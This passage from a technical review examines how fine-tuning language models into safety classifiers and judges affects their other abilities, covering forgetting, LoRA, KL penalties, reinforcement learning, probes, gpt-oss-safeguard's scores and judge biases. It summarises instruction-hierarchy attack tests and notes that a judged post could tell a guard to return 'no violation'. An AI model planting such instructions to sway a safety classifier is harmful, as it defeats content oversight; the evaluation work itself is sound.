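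Their tasks are linear regressions. A task is a vector θ of d numbers, and each example pairs a random input x with y = θᵀx plus noise. The prompt contains n such pairs and a final x whose y the model must predict. The model is a single layer of linear attention,

f(Z) = Z + (1/N) V Z Zᵀ Q Z

where Z holds the prompt with one column per example, N is the number of columns, V is the value matrix, and Q merges the query and key matrices.

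Pretraining covers many different tasks, always with examples in the prompt. In the pretrained model, Q compares the new x with the x of each example, and V passes on that example's y. The prediction is an average of the examples' answers, weighted by how well each example matches the new input. With enough examples, it approaches the right answer for any task θ. With no examples, the model has nothing to average and predicts zero.

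The researchers then fine-tuned on one task, θ₀, with no examples in the prompt. If training can change all the parameters, one optimal solution stores θ₀ in V and turns Q into a constant that gives every column the same weight. This predicts perfectly without examples. But when a user supplies n examples, the model averages its stored answer with n terms unrelated to the new input, which shrinks the stored answer's contribution to 1/(n + 1) of its original size. The model therefore predicts worse with examples than without them, even when the examples come from the task it was trained on.

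Freezing Q and training only V prevents this because it leaves the model's way of comparing inputs intact, but it lowers accuracy somewhat when there are no examples. The frozen Q multiplies what V stores by a number that varies from input to input, so some error remains even when V stores the best value, θ₀/(d + 4). The squared errors below are calculated from Lee and colleagues' formulas with d = 5, noise variance 0.1 and a task of unit strength. The lowest possible error is 0.10, and the opposite task is −θ₀.

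| Training | No examples, trained task | Many examples, trained task | Many examples, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tune everything | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tune V only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tune V only, with few-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The last row adds a few-shot loss, meaning that some training prompts include examples of θ₀. This loss removes the small remaining error on the trained task but adds error on others. For tasks of equal strength, the added error grows with (1 − ρ)², where ρ measures how similar the other task is to θ₀. In training experiments, small attention models behaved as the formulas predict.

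They also tested the idea on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by training it with LoRA on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The training answers included written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent with zero and seven examples.

| Adapters on | Humanities, 0 | Humanities, 7 | STEM, 0 | STEM, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
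| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

The seven-example columns roughly follow the theory. Training all three matrices lowered scores by 4 to 5 points, while training only the value matrix lowered them by about 2 points in humanities and almost nothing in STEM, so "preserves" is a slight overstatement. The zero-example STEM column is harder to reconcile with the theory. There, value-only training lowered the score more than training all three matrices did, and training with the few-shot loss lowered it by 18 points. The test set had only 1,000 questions over four subject areas. If they were evenly divided, each score has a sampling error of nearly 3 points, which is larger than some of the differences.

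These findings suggest a parallel for judges, although none of them involves a judge and a written policy isn't a list of worked examples. Training a guard with no policy in its prompt resembles fine-tuning without examples, which does nothing to preserve the model's ability to use its context. Training it with one fixed policy resembles fine-tuning with the few-shot loss. In-context learning came from pretraining on many tasks, which is a reason to vary the policy during training, as Inan and colleagues did when they deleted categories from Llama Guard's prompt.

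### Low-rank adapters

LoRA's thin matrices limit how the weights can change. The fullest test of how much this helps is by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics and measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science.

On programming instructions, the usual adapter sizes learned less than full fine-tuning. After four passes through the data, adapters of rank 16 and 64 solved 35.8% and 41.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. The average score on the three older tests fell to 41.4% under full fine-tuning, compared with 50.9% for rank 64. An adapter of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less.

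LoRA's results were less favourable in mathematics. At rank 256, it nearly matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K (63.4% against 64.2%) but forgot nearly as much, and Biderman and colleagues judged full fine-tuning the better tradeoff there. Raising the rank makes LoRA learn more but also forget more. Whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning, or only because it learns less, depends on the task.

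Later work supports LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning, with limits. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so its advantage doesn't come only from learning less. At large learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still forgot a substantial amount. It added a penalty for changing weights, scaled by how much each weight matters on a sample of older data, which recovered roughly 4 points. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but made learning slower or less complete.

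### General data and KL penalties

A developer can also put back the missing second term, most directly by mixing general data into the training set. Martin and Roger's instruction-following examples are the best evidence that this works for judges, and they only slightly reduced performance on the trained task. The mixture has to contain what the developer wants to protect. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on a series of tasks lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the new tasks together, which mixed only the new tasks' data, still lowered the score by 14.3 points.

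The alternative is to penalise the model for departing from its original outputs. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q over possible outputs y is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two are identical. In the toy example, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.91) + 2 × 0.47 × ln(0.47/0.045), or about 2.0. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, give the standard penalised objective as

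(loss on the labels) + λ × (average KL of the new model from the original)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They warn that the two parts often conflict, which slows training and limits accuracy on the new task. The conflict is easy to understand, because this version computes the penalty on the training inputs, where a change in output is exactly what the developer wants. The trivia question in the toy example would not be among them. A developer who wants to protect answers to trivia should compute the penalty on prompts of that kind, which need no correct answers, since the original model supplies the target.

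Their method replaces the fixed reference with one that changes during training. They first fine-tune a copy in the ordinary way, then train the original towards a blend of its current outputs and the copy's, and repeat. When the new task was one of two calculation benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning degraded other abilities by over 53% and this method by under 5%, with nearly the same gain on the new task. It isn't obvious why the method works so well. The researchers prove that an idealised version ends up with the copy's outputs on the training inputs, so the protection must come from stopping before that point or from how the more gradual training affects other inputs.

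### Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in where the training answers come from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses side by side:

supervised: −E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the supplied answers

reinforcement: −E[A(x,y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the model itself

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives answer y, and A is the answer's reward relative to other answers to the same question. A model that learns only from its own samples can't easily learn to produce outputs to which it initially gave very low probability, so among the many ways to solve a task, it tends to find one close to the original model.

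To test with little compute whether forgetting depends on how far a network's outputs move from the original's, researchers trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They then measured how much of its ability to classify clothes it had lost. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks' outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. In language models, it explained 71%. For the digit task, the researchers also worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depended on the size of the shift in outputs rather than on the training algorithm.

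The table gives Chen and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B on full-sized tasks. It lists the points gained on the trained task and the average points lost on other tasks, where a negative loss is an improvement. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
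| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

With reinforcement learning, the model lost about 7 points on instruction following and none on the other two tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, which again suggests that the benefit comes from training on the model's own samples. Supervised training could get much of the same benefit if the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and the researchers kept the correct ones. Answers written once, before training began, were not enough. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits, but the model learned a science task more slowly.

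Evidence for the KL explanation is mixed. Across Chen and colleagues' runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was a moderate 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* found that on one dataset more divergence often went with less forgetting of instructions, though with only six runs per comparison. By contrast, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics under many settings and found that both safety and helpfulness fell as divergence grew, with smaller losses in larger models.

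In a more damaging reply, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that earlier comparisons trained the supervised models too aggressively. In one of Shenfeld's later set-ups, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain on a tool-use task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on older abilities. They also revisited the MMLU row in the table above, the worst case for supervised training. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning's gain and lost essentially nothing. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that it reduced forgetting without ever reaching the same gain. Batch size may explain the disagreement, since smaller batches allow more small updates in the same number of passes through the data.

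Lowering the learning rate takes little effort, so it is the first thing to try, but it can make the loss worse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% after one pass of training on reasoning data at the higher of two learning rates, and to 40.5% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate barely improved the score. Developers therefore have to measure the model's existing abilities while they tune it.

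According to the theory behind *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning has an advantage when a task has many correct outputs and training can choose the one closest to the original model's behavior. For a judge that outputs a single token, this advantage should be small because each input has only one correct output. It should be larger for a judge that reasons before its verdict, since many different arguments can lead to the same label. None of these studies tested that prediction on judges.

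### Probes on a frozen model

The surest way to prevent the loss is to leave the model's weights unchanged. A probe is a small classification head that takes a frozen model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an output, as its input. The developer runs each labelled text through the model, records the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and trains only the probe's weight matrix W to predict the label from h. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and two labels, W has 8,192 weights. The model still writes, translates and follows instructions exactly as before.

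Training a linear probe doesn't change the model's activations h, so the probe can only use what they already express in a form it can read. Fine-tuning can teach a model to notice something it used to ignore, such as a missing caveat in medical advice. If the frozen model separates safe from unsafe texts cleanly at the chosen layer, the probe may be only slightly less accurate than a fine-tuned model. If it doesn't, more labelled examples won't close the gap. The probe's weights W also stay fitted to the policy they were trained on, even if the prompt contains a new one.

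The probe can also forget. Liang and colleagues' classifier has the same form as a probe, a linear layer over fixed representations. All the forgetting they describe happens inside that layer. Retraining a probe for a second policy may therefore make it worse at applying the first. A simple fix is to train a separate probe for each policy and run them all on the same activations, which adds very little computation.

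## What changed when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into a safety classifier?

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models fine-tuned from its open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's published scores let us compare the released models before and after fine-tuning at both sizes. The larger guard's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists the sizes as 117 billion and 21 billion weights, of which only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion are used to compute each token.

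### From a written policy to a label

The guard takes two inputs, a policy and a text to judge. In a short example documented by Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, the policy goes in the system message, the part of the prompt that sets rules for the model. The policy prohibits requests for credentials or secret keys and specifies one output for a violation and another for no violation. The user message contains the text to judge, a request for an API key. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the rule, then outputs a short machine-readable record, here a 1 and the category "secrets". To prohibit something else, the operator edits the system message.

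If an operator used this guard on the nurse's question about paracetamol, the rule about missing caveats would be part of the input. Before deciding, the model could check whether the chatbot's reply admitted any uncertainty. Developers can read the model's reasoning and set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

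OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of the approach it developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It says that approach started with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model when its judgment matched the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. It also trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models on prompts with conflicting instructions, teaching them to obey the system message over the developer's message and the developer's over the user's. It does not say how many examples or policies it used, or whether it mixed in general data.

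Even from this outline, OpenAI's training differs from Martin and Roger's main experiment, in which the model learned to answer a single question. If OpenAI varied the policy between training examples, as Meta varied the categories for Llama Guard, the training rewarded reading the prompt. We don't know how much OpenAI varied the policies.

### Labelling improved at both sizes

OpenAI's main test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model labels the text correctly under every policy. The second test uses a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, judged by OpenAI's internal policies. The third uses ToxicChat, a set of user messages to an open-source chatbot, judged by a short handwritten prompt. All figures are percentages.

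| Model | Several policies, accuracy | Moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

On the first test, fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller model's by 11.5. The untuned models were only 0.4 points apart. The smaller fine-tuned model roughly tied with gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model.

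The accuracies look low because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies came with each text, but suppose there were five and errors on them were independent. A model that was right 80% of the time on each policy would get all five right about 33% of the time, and a model that was right 86% of the time would do so about 47% of the time. On these assumptions, the larger guard's gain would be about six points per policy.

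It also doesn't say whether the test policies appeared in training. If they did, some of the gain could come from learning how OpenAI's experts apply OpenAI's rules. But there were also gains of 2.6 and 4.0 points on ToxicChat, where the short prompt was probably less familiar, although OpenAI adapted it from internal policies. This is some evidence that familiarity with the policies doesn't explain the whole gain.

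### General abilities mostly held

OpenAI also retested the models as ordinary chatbots, a use it doesn't recommend for the guards. MMMLU is a human translation of the MMLU knowledge test into 14 languages. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. SimpleQA consists of factual questions that the model must answer from memory. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

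| Test | 120b before | 120b after | 20b before | 20b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, low effort | 74.1 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| MMMLU, high effort | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| BBQ, answer missing from passage | 87 | 93 | 79 | 91 |
| BBQ, answer in passage | 90 | 95 | 89 | 93 |
| SimpleQA | 16.8 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 |

At high reasoning effort, the MMMLU scores barely changed. At low effort, they rose by 4 to 5 points. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to reason for longer at that setting, but OpenAI does not report the length of the reasoning.

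The BBQ results bear more directly on contextual reasoning, because doing well on that test requires relying on the given passage. Both models improved on both kinds of question. A classifier needs a similar skill to check a text against a policy, so training on policies may have helped, though BBQ's passages are short and its questions are simple.

### Following the right instructions got harder

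The clearest losses were in tests of the instruction hierarchy, the order of authority among the system, developer and user messages. In each test, the user tries to get something that a system or developer message forbids, such as the system prompt, a password or a phrase like "access granted". In the hijacking test, the model is allowed to say the phrase only if a secret condition is met. The table gives the percentage of attempts that the model resisted.

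| Test | 120b before | 120b after | 20b before | 20b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt extraction | 83.2 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Hijacking | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| Phrase, forbidden by system | 91.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Phrase, forbidden by developer | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |
| Password, protected by system | 96.5 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Password, protected by developer | 100.0 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

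Ten of the twelve scores fell, even though OpenAI had trained the guards on conflicts of this kind. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why. The large drops, of 5 to 22 points, all came in the three tests where the user tries to make the model output a phrase. Where the model had to keep a secret, no score fell by more than 2.5 points, and the larger model became much better at protecting its system prompt. One guess is that the guards learned to quote the text they assess, which would make them more likely to repeat a forbidden phrase even while refusing the request. OpenAI published no transcripts that could confirm this.

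OpenAI considers the instruction hierarchy less important for these models because it doesn't recommend them as the main model that users talk to. But the texts they judge often come from users. In Triton AI's example, the policy is in the system message and the text to judge is in the user message, so someone could write a post that tells the judge to return "no violation". The closest test to this case is the hijacking test, in which the smaller guard resisted only about half of the attempts, but that test used ordinary chat without a content policy. OpenAI has not published a test of whether instructions hidden in a text can change how the models label it.

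The guards also became somewhat less safe as chatbots. OpenAI measured how often each model's replies were not unsafe in a set of difficult conversations resembling real use. The score fell in nine of eleven harm categories for both the larger and the smaller model. For conversations about intent to self-harm, the larger model's score dropped from 95.0% to 86.4%. For advice on violent crime, the smaller model's dropped from 74.4% to 65.7%. A notable exception was sexual content involving minors, where the smaller model's score rose from 86.6% to 96.7%. OpenAI describes the declines as minor and the performance as generally on par. Without sample sizes, it's hard to tell which individual changes are real, but 18 declines out of 22 suggest a small general loss. That loss shouldn't matter to an operator who uses the guard only for labels.

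The smaller model's score fell more than the larger one's in every instruction-hierarchy test. The smaller model also became slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, while the larger model became slightly better. This fits Lobo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning harmed their smallest model most. On the difficult conversations, though, the larger model's average score across categories fell by 3.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the smaller model.

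### How far the comparison goes

Fine-tuning made both models better at applying written policies and worse at resisting some instructions from users. This selective damage doesn't look like the collapse of mT5, which answered "True" to everything. OpenAI disclosed that it used reinforcement learning, which may help explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues found that it caused less forgetting than standard supervised training. OpenAI did not train a comparison version on labels alone, so its results don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of including a policy in every prompt.

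OpenAI's tests also leave out much of contextual reasoning. The difficult conversations have many turns, but OpenAI scored only whether the reply was unsafe. It didn't test whether the fine-tuned models can combine facts from a long document or carry out a task in several steps, and it didn't rerun a general instruction-following test such as IFEval.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself. The nearest independent check is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 systems for filtering chatbot traffic. Untuned gpt-oss-20b detected 61.9% of harmful requests and 78.8% of harmful replies, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 89.0% and 90.2%. Both had false-positive rates near zero. These gaps are large, but the safeguard model used its own input format, while the untuned model got only a brief instruction to answer 1 or 0. The untuned model also gave no verdict on about 276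 of 1,400 requests, compared with about 9 for the safeguard model, and *BELLS-O* excludes such cases from its rates. Part of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore be that the model more often finishes with a usable label.

Their results also reverse one of OpenAI's comparisons. Untuned gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5% of harmful requests, more than the smaller guard, but it trailed that guard by 11 points in OpenAI's multi-policy test. The benchmark's requests are all clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so a model with broad knowledge may need little help from a policy or special training.

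Prompted general models did better than gpt-oss-safeguard on two harder tests. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on unfamiliar policies, and *SafePro* (2026) tested them on unsafe instructions to professional AI agents. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the untuned gpt-oss models, which might have done even worse than gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Other guards beside their base models

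*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment at NVIDIA. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts and replies. The first learned to output labels directly. The second learned to reason before labelling by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The third learned from the same reasoning shortened to one sentence.

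The evaluation included ordinary safety benchmarks and two tests with custom policies. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA describes settings in which the usual assumptions don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs, so its policies can contradict what a guard model learned in training. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safety benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
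|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |

Training on labels alone raised the DynaGuardrail score by 12.5 points and barely changed the score on CoSA, which tests how well a model applies policies that conflict with its training. Full reasoning added 6 points on CoSA. On the other tests, one sentence of reasoning worked just as well, so a developer who used only those tests might shorten the reasoning to save time and unknowingly lose 4.5 points on CoSA.

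Narrow training can also help a model learn a new set of rules through further training. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and its base model, Llama2-7b, on ToxicChat. Llama Guard trained on 20% of the data matched the base model trained on all of it.

The least favourable results come from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave two guards and their base models Bluesky's policy. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Llama Guard 4 flagged 7.5% and its base model, Llama 4 Scout, flagged 6.7%. The guard caught 50% of the harmful posts, against 83% for the base model, and its precision was 16%, against 30%. A different threshold can't explain this, because the guard flagged slightly more posts and still caught fewer harmful ones. The random sample contained only about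 27 harmful posts, but the gap was just as wide on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where the guard caught 61% and the base model 96%.

The guard still made some use of the prompt. Its F1 on the random posts was 14% with its own harm categories and 24% with Bluesky's policy. The base model reached 44%. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed set of categories limits how far a prompt can steer a guard. That may be right, but Llama Guard 4 is also much smaller than Scout, and Meta trained it to judge chatbot conversations, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

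The second guard, Shieldstral, was built to accept different policies. It caught 96% of the harmful posts in the random sample, compared with 88% for its Mistral base model, but flagged 34% of all posts, compared with 10%. Much of that difference could come from a lower threshold for flagging posts. But on posts similar to ones that Bluesky had moderated, the two models caught nearly the same share of harmful posts (96% and 95%), and Shieldstral's precision was 51%, compared with 61% for the base model, so the fine-tuned model was somewhat worse at telling acceptable posts from harmful ones.

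## How reliable is a prompted general model as a judge?

The reliability of a prompted general model depends heavily on whether the question has a right answer.

### Agreement with people and with correct answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted general models on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench contains pairs of chatbot answers and records which answer human experts preferred. JudgeBench labels answers for correctness in subjects including mathematics and coding. RewardBench pairs a good response with a rejected one. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the label, excluding pairs labelled as ties.

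| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9 | 96.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 94.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on JudgeBench was 30 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its agreement with experts on MT-Bench was less than two points higher. Newer models are much better at recognising a correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people will prefer. Disagreement among the experts probably limits MT-Bench scores. A good result on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of a good result on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on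 JudgeBench.

Raw agreement flatters a judge, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only 0.51, and Norman and colleagues found a similar gap for every judge. Chance explains only part of the gap, because with two equally common labels, p_e is 0.5 and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure excludes and kappa seems to include. If so, the judges agree with people fairly well when people see a clear winner, but much less when they also have to decide whether there is a clear winner.

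### Preference for a position

Experimenters measure position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge picks the first position half the time. Norman and colleagues' judges deviated from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 points (Qwen 3 8B). Reasoning models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4.

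This average can hide inconsistency, because a judge that leans towards the first answer on some pairs and the second on others may still average 50%. The flip rate, the share of pairs where the verdict changes when the answers are swapped, counts both kinds of lean.

The bias also varies with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test on summaries and found 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. On Norman and colleagues' chatbot answers, the same model was off by only 4.1 points. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't measure a model's bias on one task and rely on the same correction for others.

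Strong models can be very sensitive to the order in which options are presented when the choice is difficult. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a model insert one methodological flaw into a copy of each. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. The judge had to say which design was sounder. Over 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 66% of the time, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. The order therefore decided its verdict on 46% of pairs, and it was wrong in both orders on the remaining 11%. The newer Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. A developer should expect better rates on ordinary material, because the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy.

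Opus 4.6 often identified the planted flaw when it saw a pair in one order, but gave the wrong verdict when the order was reversed. For the pairs it got right in only one order, the researchers gave Opus 4.7 its explanations and a description of the flaw. Opus 4.7 judged that 92% of the explanations for the correct verdicts had identified the flaw. In one published example, a model criticized a design for leaving failed cases out of a calculation, then praised the same omission when the designs were swapped.

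The usual remedy is to count contradictory verdicts as ties, but this would leave Opus 4.6 without a verdict on almost half of these pairs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is greatest when the answers are close in quality, so ties will be most common among close pairs, where a developer most needs a decision. A judge can instead score each answer separately, which removes the effect of order but also loses the direct comparison.

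More reasoning may help too. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found reasoning models almost immune to the order of information, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions and collections of documents. Comparing two nearly identical designs appears to be harder, since the models Ebadian and colleagues tested were also reasoning models.

### Preference for length and for a model's own writing

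*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that judges systematically prefer longer responses, even when the extra text is irrelevant. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in the two answers' lengths was below 0.011. They used only one set of judging instructions, so the bias might appear with other prompts. The correlation also doesn't separate bias from merit, because a longer answer is sometimes better. A stricter test would be to pad an answer without adding content and check whether the verdict changes.

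If length affects the verdicts, the guide suggests either cutting responses to a fixed length or telling the judge to penalise padding. Cutting responses could remove something that matters, such as a caveat at the end of medical advice.

Current models may instead respond to subtler signs of quality, which an instruction to ignore length would not address. Ebadian and colleagues read the explanations for wrong verdicts and found that models rewarded flawed designs for being specific, openly disclosed or conventional. One model preferred a design that used leaked information, and gave the explicit disclosure of the leak as its reason.

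A judge may also favour its own writing. An experimenter can test for this by having the judge compare its own answers with another model's and checking whether it picks its own more often than human raters pick them. The human ratings are needed because the judge's answers may be better. Norman and colleagues' bias audit covered position and length but not this preference. Using a judge from a different model family should reduce the problem, although models trained on each other's outputs may share some preferences.

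### Prompt wording and repeated runs

Small additions to a prompt can change a judge's verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on pairs of code samples and attached various cues to the incorrect one. Four kinds of cue consistently lowered accuracy and two raised it. The effects were larger on hard items.

Larger models are also sensitive to wording. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had rated higher. They varied whether the prompt included the researchers' scoring rubric and examples of their past ratings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

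| Judge | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |

The rubric helped most models. Adding examples to it helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol but lowered Opus 5's score by 10 points. With only 92 pairs, many of these differences could be due to chance. But judging by the models' explanations, the results may be mixed because models given examples often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. Opus 5 scored 62% when prompted for its own opinion and 51% when prompted to predict the researcher's.

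A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt, depending partly on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Repeatable verdicts are not necessarily good ones, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had reliability scores of at least 0.95 across repeated runs, but they also had the two largest position biases of the 21 judges.

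A swap test picks up this random variation along with any position bias. Baig and colleagues separated the two by also repeating each question in the same order. Fable 5's stated probabilities moved by about 4 points on average whether or not the order changed, so position had no visible effect. Qwen3.7-Max's moved by 16 points on a plain repeat and 25 after a swap. Ebadian and colleagues asked each question only once per order, so some of Opus 4.6's contradictions may be noise. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because models that got only one order right usually did so when the sound design came first.

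Averaging several runs reduces random variation but leaves a consistent bias in place. Averaging over both orders reduces both, at twice the cost.

### Research proposals, where stronger models have not helped

TASTE tests judgment on questions with no answer key. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, so a preference for its own writing could not favour either proposal in a pair.

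The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Human experts match an estimated 77%, based on the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one of those researchers had scored both proposals.

The 95% interval is about 50% to 70% for Fable 5 and, by a similar calculation, about 68% to 86% for the experts. The 17-point gap could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 31 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

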